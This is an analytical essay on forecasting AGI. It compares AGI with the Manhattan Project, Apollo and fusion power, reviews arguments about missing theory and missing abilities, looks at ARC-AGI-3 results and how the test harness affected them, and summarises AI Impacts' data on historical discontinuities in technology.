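The Soviet Union had the same physics and the same goal but never landed anyone on the Moon. Its Moon rocket, the N1, had thirty engines in its first stage, and the builders never fired the complete stage on the ground, to save time and money. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed. The N1 counts against treating Apollo as proof that a clear goal and known physics produce a result on time.

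### Fusion power

Physicists have pursued controlled fusion since the early 1950s, and they too had a clear target. The easiest reaction joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to make helium and a neutron. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how good a reactor has to be. The fuel is a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose, and it must keep its heat long enough for the reaction to replace what escapes. In its modern form the condition is roughly

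n × T × τ ≥ 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

where n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature in thousands of electron volts, and τ is how long the plasma holds its heat. At 150 million degrees and a density 250,000 times lower than that of air, τ has to be a little over two seconds.

Physicists understood the fusion reaction well, but they lacked a theory of how heat escapes the plasma. They hoped that particles would leak out of a magnetic field slowly, by colliding with one another, but turbulence carried them out far faster. Nobody could predict how a larger machine would behave without building one. The common description of fusion as known physics waiting on engineering is therefore only half true.

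Early forecasts of fusion power were badly wrong. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion energy within two decades. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who had helped to split the lithium atom, said he was 90% certain that neutrons from a British machine called ZETA came from the kind of fusion a reactor needs. He was wrong, and his laboratory withdrew the claim in the spring.

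Progress was quick once Soviet physicists reported in 1968 that a doughnut-shaped design, the tokamak, held heat much better than other designs. Over the next three decades, the product of plasma density, temperature and energy confinement time improved at about the pace of computer chips. In 1997 the European machine JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. Further progress required a much bigger machine, ITER, which seven partners agreed to build in 2006. They planned to produce its first plasma in 2016. In 2024 ITER's managers set out a schedule in which research starts in 2034 and operation with deuterium and tritium starts in 2039.

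The National Ignition Facility in California heats a tiny capsule of fusion fuel with lasers. Its scientists aimed by 2012 to get more energy out of the fuel than the lasers delivered, but didn't do so until December 2022. In April 2025 they got 8.6 megajoules from a laser pulse of about 2.1 megajoules. But the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so the fusion energy was only about 3% of the electricity used.

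Other recent experiments have made progress on separate parts of the problem. In February 2025 the French tokamak WEST held a plasma for 22 minutes, though it wasn't burning deuterium and tritium. In January 2026 researchers on China's EAST tokamak reported stable plasmas well above a density limit that had constrained such machines for decades. The next month the American company Helion said its prototype had reached 150 million degrees. None of these machines supplied electricity. A commercial plant would have to make its own tritium, because one producing a gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 55 kilograms a year, more than the world's civilian stock. Its walls would also have to survive years of neutron bombardment.

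Fusion's defenders blame its slow progress on a lack of money. In 1976, American government planners drew up five schedules with different budgets. The schedule with the largest budget had a demonstration plant running by 1990, while the one with the smallest never produced one. Actual budgets soon fell below the smallest. American spending on magnetic fusion peaked in the early 1980s at about 0.01% of GDP, a fortieth of Apollo's peak share.

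This defence is good but incomplete. The planners of 1976 could not know how turbulence would behave in machines nobody had built. The National Ignition Facility received its funding, some $3.5 billion, and still reached its goal ten years late because the computer simulations had been too optimistic.

### AGI on the same five points

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Fusion power | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
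| Theory at the start | Fission, but no chain reaction yet | Orbits and rocket performance | The reaction, but not how plasma loses heat | Disputed |
| Sign of success | An explosion | A landing and safe return | A plant that sells electricity | No agreed test |
| Peak yearly spending, share of US GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | About 0.01% | Up to 2.3% in 2026, much of it for other things |
| Time taken | 3½ years | 8 years | Over 70 years so far | Depends on the starting date |
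| Main threats | Isotope separation, plutonium-240 | Engine instability, the 1967 fire | Turbulence, materials, low budgets | Possibly a missing idea, or a loss of funding |

AGI is about as old a project as fusion if it began when researchers founded AI as a field in 1956. But DeepMind set out to build AGI in 2010, and the most expensive training runs are more recent still. Someone who counts from those training runs will expect AGI much sooner than someone who counts from 1956.

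Spending is easier to measure, though not as easy as it looks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, lists the capital spending that four companies plan for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. That comes to as much as $740 billion. The St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment* has US GDP running at $32,475 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. So

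740 / 32,475 ≈ 2.3%

which is between five and six times the peak share of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. In absolute terms the gap is larger. The two projects together cost $120 billion in 2008 dollars, or about $185 billion today. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports.

But this total doesn't measure spending on AGI research. Capital spending covers buildings and equipment, including Amazon's warehouses and data centres that rent ordinary computing to businesses. Many of the AI chips are used to answer customers' questions and never to train new models. Some of the construction is outside the United States, so dividing the total by American GDP overstates the share. On the other hand, the total leaves out researchers' salaries and spending by every other company, including SpaceX, which plans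 to spend up to $88 billion.

To match the older projects' 0.4% of GDP today, the companies would have to spend about $130 billion of the $740 billion, or 18%, on making AI more capable. They don't publish how much they spend on this, but the share is unlikely to be far below 18%. The effort is therefore probably at least on the scale of Apollo, and it may be several times larger.

Funding for AGI is also less secure. Groves and NASA had one customer, the government, while AI companies have to satisfy investors. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who point out that neither project depended on wide adoption. On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly over fears about AI spending. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that of the four companies and SpaceX, only Microsoft generated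 more cash in the third quarter than it spent. Still, people pay for AI that falls well short of AGI, whereas an unfinished atomic bomb is worthless, as is a fusion reactor that consumes more energy than it produces.

### The case against the Manhattan comparison

The best-known objections come from Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written in 2019, when calls for a crash programme in AI were already common. They argue that the Manhattan Project succeeded because the hard science was done, the technical problem was narrow, an unusual number of the world's best physicists were in one country and could work on one goal, the money was nearly unlimited, and everyone feared Hitler would get the bomb first. They thought none of this properly applied to AI.

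They wrote that no AI project was spending anywhere near as much as the Manhattan Project had, and that the whole world might spend that much over several decades. The world did so in less than one decade.

The objections about talent and fear have also weakened. AI researchers are still spread across rival companies, not gathered in one place as scientists were at Los Alamos, but rivals try different approaches at once, which Groves had to arrange deliberately. Fear of a German bomb was enough to drive the Allies, even though, as Martin and Halina themselves note, the German project was nowhere near a weapon. AI companies plainly believe that their competitors are close behind.

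The remaining objections, that the science was settled and the problem was narrow, matter most. Martin and Halina overstate the first when they say that the project had to do very little nuclear physics, since Segrè's measurement was nuclear physics and ruled out one of the two bomb designs a year before the test. But their main claim still holds. In 1942 the builders could list what they had to do: separate uranium-235, make plutonium, and bring enough of either together quickly. Most AGI researchers don't agree on any such list, and they dispute whether the field needs a theory of intelligence before it can write one.

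Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, is one of the people spending the money, and he seems to agree that the science is unsettled. Lightsource (2026), a software company's blog, quotes him calling the construction of AI data centres "the biggest scientific bet our civilization has ever made". He contrasted it with the railways, which cost even more but used technology people already knew how to build.

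### The runway

The best reply to Martin and Halina is that the science does come first, but once it is far enough along, a huge increase in funding could greatly speed up the rest. Levin and Maas call this stage the "runway" in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 workshop paper. At that point the key ideas exist and the remaining problems are well defined. Work that would otherwise take more than a decade could then be done in between three and a half and eight years, which is how long the Manhattan Project and Apollo took.

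They explain it with a problem's surface area, meaning how many people can usefully work on it at once. They argue that in 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. Ten years later there were separate jobs for metallurgists, chemists and explosives experts, and spending more money made the work go faster.

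Levin and Maas thought AI was most likely still short of the runway, but might already be there if making existing models bigger was enough. They also considered a world without a runway, in which one last idea suddenly turns existing computers into AGI before a sprint could help. They thought this unlikely because the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the big physics experiments had all needed large-scale engineering. But these examples are all famous engineering projects that succeeded, so they were bound to fit that pattern. The list leaves out discoveries such as X-rays, which Röntgen found with equipment that many laboratories already owned.

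Their paper is more useful for the signs it proposes for telling when a runway is in view. Several are now present. Progress depends heavily on capital as well as talent, teams are trying many approaches in parallel, and an experiment on a model can give results in days, whereas a new fusion machine can take decades. Researchers can also measure how some kinds of performance improve with computing power, but not how much computing power AGI would need. They still lack an agreed set of sub-problems whose solutions would together amount to AGI.

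The remaining sign is how well-informed people behave. In 2020 no AI laboratory had a budget of several billion dollars a year, and Levin and Maas took this as evidence that insiders saw no runway. They scaled the Manhattan Project's share of GDP to about $80 billion a year and thought private companies effectively could not spend that much. Amazon now plans to spend nearly three times that amount. By Levin and Maas's reasoning, this is evidence that insiders now see a runway.

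This is some evidence, but companies also build data centres because customers are paying to use today's models. Sponsors can also misjudge how close they are, as Levin and Maas say the US military's research agency did when it spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on the Strategic Computing Initiative, in pursuit of something like AGI. They add that if nine sprints out of ten are premature, the tenth still matters. That is a good reason to prepare for AGI, but it doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive.

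### What made a date predictable

The Manhattan Project and Apollo both finished later than their early plans, but fusion is much further behind. The bomb took about three and a half years instead of three, and the Moon landing took eight instead of the hoped-for six or so. ITER was first planned to take ten years and is now expected to take twenty-eight. Bhabha's forecast of controlled fusion energy within two decades is now about seven decades old.

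Money explains only part of this. Federal energy research in the late 1970s averaged about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo, but achieved much less. The Congressional Research Service attributes the difference largely to goals. Apollo had a single goal, while the energy programme was supposed to make supplies more diverse, cheaper and cleaner, aims that sometimes conflicted. It also had to sell the result to private buyers, and it had no clear end point.

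A clear goal wasn't enough either, because fusion researchers have had one since Lawson published his criterion. The biggest difference is that engineers on the bomb and Moon projects could calculate most of what they needed before building it, such as the number of times uranium gas had to pass through a barrier or the weight of a rocket. Where they couldn't, as with the F-1 engine and the implosion lenses, they could test a design, change it and soon test it again. They also had alternatives when a method failed. Fusion researchers had to build each larger machine to find out how it behaved, and each one took years. Soviet engineers gave up the advantage of quick, repeated tests when they skipped the full ground test of the N1 Moon rocket, and they found its faults in flight.

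AI developers can test ideas quickly, have several approaches to try and have more money than the Manhattan Project had. But they have no agreed way to tell when they have reached AGI, and they cannot calculate how much computing power it will take. They can forecast when a data centre of a given size will open about as well as NASA could forecast when a rocket would be ready. Predicting whether that data centre will be big enough for AGI is more like predicting in 1960 how large a fusion reactor would have to be.

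## Is a basic model of intelligence still missing?

Fusion researchers in 1960 knew they did not understand why plasma lost its heat so fast. AI researchers disagree about whether they are missing anything comparable. The argument is confusing because people use "something is missing" to mean different things. Some mean that science has no theory of intelligence. Others mean that today's systems lack particular abilities, such as learning continuously from experience, or that the present architecture could never acquire those abilities, no matter how much money is spent on it.

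People often switch between these claims, but each needs different evidence. Engineers might build AGI without a theory of intelligence. A system that lacks an ability today might gain it next year from a larger training run or a better memory. Only the claim about architecture implies that the companies are building the wrong kind of system.

### Deutsch's missing theory

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, made the best-known case that a theory is missing, in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He is certain that AGI is possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process, including those in the brain. But he wrote that the field had made no progress in six decades towards a program that could do what the brain does, and that nobody in 2012 was better at writing one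 than Alan Turing would have been.

Deutsch blames a philosophical mistake. He thinks people are special because they create new explanations, and he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that they never derive these from data but guess them and then look for errors in the guess. Deutsch (2019) reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create this kind of knowledge. On his view, improving a machine that turns experiences and rewards into behaviour therefore brings AGI no closer. The full essay, *Creative blocks*, adds that programmers cannot specify this ability as they do every other feature of a program, such as the output of a chess program, because nobody can say in advance what an undiscovered theory should look like.

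Deutsch thinks it plausible that "just a single idea" stands between us and AGI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever, so he doesn't conclude that AGI is far away. He argues that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the instructions for doing it must lie in the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees.

This genetic argument is weaker than it looks, because it counts only what evolution had to add to an ape, and nobody has written a program with an ape's intelligence. The small genetic difference is also consistent with the scaling view. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, so the difference may mostly have made the same kind of brain larger.

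In one sense, a theory of intelligence already exists. Genewein and colleagues call the far end of the scale of machine intelligence "theoretically well understood". They mean AIXI, the idealised agent that gets the highest possible score on their measure. AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far, gives a program *k* bits long a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, and picks the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. There are about 10³⁰ programs of just 100 bits to consider, and no general method can tell which programs will ever finish running. So the theory defines perfect performance for a machine with unlimited computing power. Nobody has a theory of how well a finite machine can do with limited data, which is what an engineer would want.

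Deutsch has held his position as AI has improved. *Knowledge Creation and AI*, Siskin's notes on a later talk, lists among Deutsch's points that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. But Deutsch has also accepted a test for AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. The choice of problem matters most to him, because he thinks human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations. The test sets a very high bar for general intelligence, since no human has solved quantum gravity.

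### Missing abilities and the limits of the architecture

François Chollet, who created a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, thinks the problem is how people measure intelligence. He defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) explains that a developer can get a high score on a task by training a system on enough data, and the score is then little guide to how the system would handle something new. By Chollet's definition, if two systems play a game equally well, the one that needed less practice and less built-in knowledge is more intelligent.

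By this standard, Chollet thought large language models were a detour. In 2024 he said OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, a remark Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He mainly criticized pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast amount of writing. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". He expected progress to come from systems that work out a solution to each new problem as they meet it, much as a human programmer does.

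Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar complaint in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said models generalise dramatically worse than people, and compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours. That student wins contests, but another who practised for 100 hours and has a feel for the subject will probably have the better career. Sutskever thought the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research, but he still expected a system that learns like a human within five to twenty years.

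Language models train on far more language than children hear. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much. Defenders of language models reply that pretraining is closer to evolution than to childhood, and that a fair comparison would measure how fast a trained model learns something new.

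Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, goes further and says the architecture is at fault. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models, systems that learn to predict how the world will change and plan with those predictions. His most precise argument against language models, from 2023, concerns the way they write one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability

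(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is almost never right. The algebra is correct, but it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Models that reason at length before answering often notice an error and go back to correct it, and they now write long proofs that computers have verified.

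Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has a different objection. In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, he says that current models are large feedforward circuits, which pass information once through a fixed series of layers. He argues that such a circuit must be enormous to represent some simple concepts, "essentially as a glorified lookup table", and that it leaves gaps. He gives the example of Go, where ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman programs. In 2023 a strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against one of the best programs by slowly surrounding its stones in a pattern it did not recognize as a threat.

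The objection is sound for a single pass through the network. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and shuffles them. If the shuffle is long enough, theorists have good reason to think that no transformer (the design behind today's language models) with a fixed number of layers can work out in one pass where the ball ended up. But a model that writes down the ball's position after each swap can track it easily, because everything it writes becomes input for the next pass. Reasoning models work in roughly this way, so what limits a single pass doesn't necessarily limit the whole system.

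### What researchers think

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. AAAI published the survey in March 2025 in a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, and many news stories about the limits of AI cite it.

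Live Science reported this as a claim about scaling up large language models, which is narrower than the statement respondents judged. Neither version implies that AGI is far away, since someone could find the missing piece within a year.

The sample has limits too. The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation and only 19% corporate research, although companies build nearly all the largest models. Respondents could also skip topics. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. If the AGI questions were also optional and had similar response rates, the 76% would represent between about 110 and 200 people who had chosen to answer. The survey is good evidence that doubt was widespread among academics in early 2025, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

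The panel's own list of gaps is more informative. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* highlights long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory for past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world. However, the report's chapter on embodied AI finds no intrinsic obstacle to building an agent with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, though it says no one can do this yet.

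A year later, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly wrote that there is "relatively broad consensus" that the current paradigm is not enough for human-level AGI. They describe this paradigm as pretraining on human data, then several rounds of fine-tuning, after which the model's parameters no longer change. It also includes the long reasoning, searches of outside documents and software tools that developers add when the model is in use.

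That sounds like the AAAI result, but Genewein and colleagues draw a gentler conclusion. They distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. An evolution is something a large research community is already pursuing with frontier-scale models, such as a much longer working memory, continual learning, or training agents in interactive environments. They think some of these will be necessary for AGI. A paradigm shift would replace the current approach, perhaps with artificial neurons that communicate in spikes, as neurons in the brain do. They expect paradigm shifts to come when the current approach reaches its limits, and they think the timing is nearly impossible to predict.

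This distinction is useful because it separates "today's recipe is incomplete" from "nobody knows how to complete it", but it is blurry. The DeepMind report lists explicit world models among the possible paradigm shifts and, a page later, robust internal world models among the evolutions. The recipe also keeps changing. Over the past year, the later stages of training have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more, so the "current approaches" that AAAI's respondents judged are not quite the ones companies use now.

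Some academics think nothing essential is missing. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue in a *Nature* commentary, described in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that today's systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They and Chollet disagree partly over definitions, but he at least has experimental tests for the missing abilities.

### ARC-AGI-3

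Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, launched its third test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. The player faces an unfamiliar turn-based game on a two-dimensional grid, with no instructions, and has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The games assume only basic knowledge, such as the idea of an object, so memorised facts help little.

Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People were able to solve every game. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a program loses marks for taking more. The score is therefore a rough measure of intelligence as Chollet defines it, because each action adds to the program's experience.

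The best models did very poorly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By July, OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached 7.8%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference lies in the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, keeping only a record of moves and brief notes, and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarised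 old material instead of deleting it, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize later tested Astra with an adapter that does the same.

With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort. Without it, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Astra could evidently work out the games but was much worse at choosing what to write down for later. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust the higher score. That is too harsh, because the human players remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, and nobody would test how well a person learns a game by wiping their memory after every turn. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, which is reasonable.

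What looked like a missing ability in the spring was partly a lack of memory, and engineers added memory with ordinary software. That was a modest change, and in DeepMind's terms it counts as an evolution of the paradigm.

Astra also built what look very much like world models. It described each game in a compact notation of its own, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in which order. In a separate trial that let it run code, it faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. This is guessing and testing on a small scale, close to the process Deutsch describes, although Astra did not choose the problem.

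ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but it acknowledged that this was wrong. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

None of this makes Astra an AGI, and ARC Prize had said before anyone scored well that even a perfect score would not be proof. The games are small, and each has fixed rules and a definite end. Astra's parameters don't change as it plays, so it learns a game only by keeping notes about it. Programs entered in ARC Prize's annual contest, which must be able to run offline, have also scored well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%, and that the best score on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose in a year from 24.03% to 91.25%. Nobody claims that these entries are close to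 AGI, so a high score on an ARC test must be possible without most of what people mean by general intelligence.

### Predictions that AI has overtaken

Other claims about what AI can't do have held up just as poorly. In the spring of 2025, Live Science reported that some AAAI respondents had suggested that test scores had reached a plateau and that GPT-5 might never appear. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. In late 2025, critics could still argue that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field. The following year, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s.

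In January 2026, the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described the reasoning of frontier models as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that they reason well only about things their training covered. Eight months later, Astra was mastering games that ARC Prize had designed to be unfamiliar. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted fast progress in mid-January, but by early March even its forecast for software tasks already looked too cautious.

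Chollet was more right than this list suggests. He said that bigger pretraining runs would not produce systems that can handle unfamiliar problems, but that having systems work on each problem as it comes would. Astra does a lot of this. His view that language models were a detour looks wrong, since the systems that now beat his tests grew out of those models.

Failed predictions don't show that every remaining gap will close as quickly, because people who collect them tend to leave out the predictions that held up. Continual learning, in which a model keeps changing its own parameters as it works, is still a research problem. Performance on practical work is also uneven. The AGI Society lists Astra's scores as 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

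### Inventions that came before their theories

Deutsch compares building AGI without the right philosophy to curing infectious diseases by balancing the humours, the bodily fluids that doctors once blamed for illness. But Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, more than sixty years before Louis Pasteur and others established that germs cause disease. Jenner relied on the observation that milkmaids who had caught cowpox seemed to be safe from smallpox.

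Steam power also came well before its theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 turned only about half a per cent of the energy in its coal into work, but it could pump water out of a mine. James Watt greatly reduced the waste in the 1760s by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. Carnot's theory of such engines came more than a century after Newcomen's engine, and it still wrongly treated heat as a kind of fluid.

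The available theory of wings was worse than none, because a formula derived from Newton's mechanics predicted less than a twentieth of the actual lift on a flat plate tilted at five degrees. The Wrights got their figures from a wind tunnel instead. Between 1902 and 1906, Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Zhukovsky in Russia worked out how to calculate the lift of a wing, but Ludwig Prandtl did not extend this to wings of limited length until 1918.

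The nuclear reactor, by contrast, needed a theory first. Chemists had discovered fission by accident without one, but a pile that is slightly too small produces no useful power, so a tinkerer would have had no reason to build a bigger one. Fermi's team persisted because they knew from the physics what to measure in each failed pile and how far they still had to go.

This suggests that people can build an invention without a theory if crude versions already do something useful and the builders can see whether each change helps. If nothing happens below a threshold, somebody has to know in advance that the threshold exists.

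Machine learning has mostly followed the pattern of steam. Crude models are useful, and developers can measure the effect of every change. Theory has often arrived late or been discouraging. For example, textbook statistics suggested that a network with far more parameters than training examples would memorise the examples and fail on anything new. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained such networks on images with random labels, and the networks memorised the labels perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also did well on new images, which the usual theory could not explain.

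Researchers have failed to explain even widely used tools. In 2015 two Google researchers introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network and makes training much faster. They thought it worked by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. Three years later a team at MIT deliberately made those inputs unstable again, and the networks trained almost as quickly. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, found small changes that improved the transformer, offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Genewein and colleagues note that gains in algorithmic efficiency have come largely from many small improvements, with only a few breakthroughs as large as the transformer.

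The lack of a theory is poor evidence that AGI is far away. Deutsch has a good reply, which is that a century of better steam engines never produced an aeroplane. In the full version of his essay, he compares expecting AGI without understanding it to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough. But if he were right, language models should have kept failing at unfamiliar problems as they improved. Instead, OpenAI's models went from under 1% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 within months, even with the harness that erased their reasoning.

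Working without a theory can still slow progress. The second vaccine for a human disease, Pasteur's against rabies, came in 1885, nearly ninety years after Jenner's. Jenner's method relied on the lucky fact that cowpox protects against smallpox, which was no help in preventing cholera. In TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, Russell complains that companies have invested vastly in scaling without comparable efforts to understand what they are building.

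Answers that a computer can check may be AI's equivalent of cowpox. In mathematics, programming and games, developers can train a model by letting it try repeatedly and rewarding its successful attempts. Much human work has no such test. It may take years, for example, to recognise that a hiring decision was good. Genewein and colleagues regard the lack of scalable ways to evaluate AI's work as one of the most plausible practical obstacles to AI that improves itself. If progress stalls on tasks without such a test while mathematics scores keep rising, the case that an idea is missing will be much stronger.

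## Measured trends: how often technology has jumped

Estimating how often breakthroughs come suddenly requires measuring many technologies in the same way and counting the jumps, rather than relying on memorable cases. The main attempt is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, which last substantially updated it in April 2020.

### How AI Impacts measured a jump

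The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, searched Google for graphs with sudden steps and, according to Discover magazine, offered $50 to $500 for strong cases. They either did not finish investigating or never examined about fifty of the suggestions.

AI Impacts also had to choose what to measure. A better cotton gin, the machine that pulls seeds out of cotton, might let one worker clean more cotton in a day, lower the cost, or injure fewer people. The researchers usually chose based on which data they could find. They left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street around the time her household discovered the cheapest shop.

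To size a jump, they asked how long the old trend would have taken to get there. Suppose the record on some measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate, but five years have passed anyway, so the machine is 95 years early:

(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95

AI Impacts counts an advance as a discontinuity if it comes at least ten years early, and as a large one if it comes at least a hundred years early. This machine falls just short of the hundred-year threshold. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress comes at once, the discontinuity is zero.

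The old rate is the average between two points in the record. A researcher judged whether the trend looked linear (adding the same amount each year) or exponential (growing by the same percentage each year). When progress sped up, the researcher generally started a new trend only at the third fast point, so two big advances in a row could both count as jumps.

Measuring an advance in years of progress makes it look bigger in a slow field than in a fast one. If the record in the example had been rising by 20 units a year, the new machine would have been only five years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts would not have counted it.

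A jump also means little if the earlier trend was irregular, because the next point could have been almost anywhere. Columbus crossed the Atlantic much faster on his second voyage than on his first, a jump of 1,465 years. But a single earlier crossing doesn't establish a trend, and he didn't know where he was going on that one. To deal with such cases, Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, called a jump robust if she judged that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend.

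### From gunpowder to the atomic bomb

The largest robust jump in the study was in explosives, which are scored by the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, the best score rose from around 0.5, for early gunpowder, to around 2. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, scored about 4,500, since it weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of roughly 21,000 tonnes of TNT.

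If progress was exponential, explosives became four times as powerful every thousand years. Going from 2 to 4,500 means multiplying by 2,250, which takes

ln(2,250) / ln(4) × 1,000 ≈ 5,600 years

These are round numbers. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses its own data points and gets a jump of about 7,000 years. Leaving out early gunpowder changes the slope of the old trend, but the jump is still more than 3,000 years. Rick Korzekwa, another AI Impacts researcher, reports that conventional explosives improved by 20% in the century before the bomb. At that rate, the jump would be about 4,200 years. A straight line gives an absurd three million years, because the score rose by only 1.5 points in a thousand years and would have to gain another 4,500.

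The choice of figure hardly matters, because even the smallest is thirty times AI Impacts' threshold for a large discontinuity, and no reasonable extrapolation from earlier explosives comes close to 4,500.

The atomic bomb suddenly increased how much destruction one aircraft could carry, but it did not at first make destruction cheaper. In 2014 dollars, an extra atomic bomb in the mid-1940s cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT itself cost about $10,400. Spreading the whole cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by the end of 1946 raises the figure to about $111,000. These comparisons are rough, partly because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares cost per death instead, and finds atomic bombs competitive with firebombing during the war and about ten times cheaper by 1950.

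### The ten largest clear jumps

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. They had 88 such jumps from 63 events, since one event can break records on several measures. Only ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century.

| Event | Date | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
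| Steamship Great Eastern | 1858 | Largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German weapon | 1918 | Greatest altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 |
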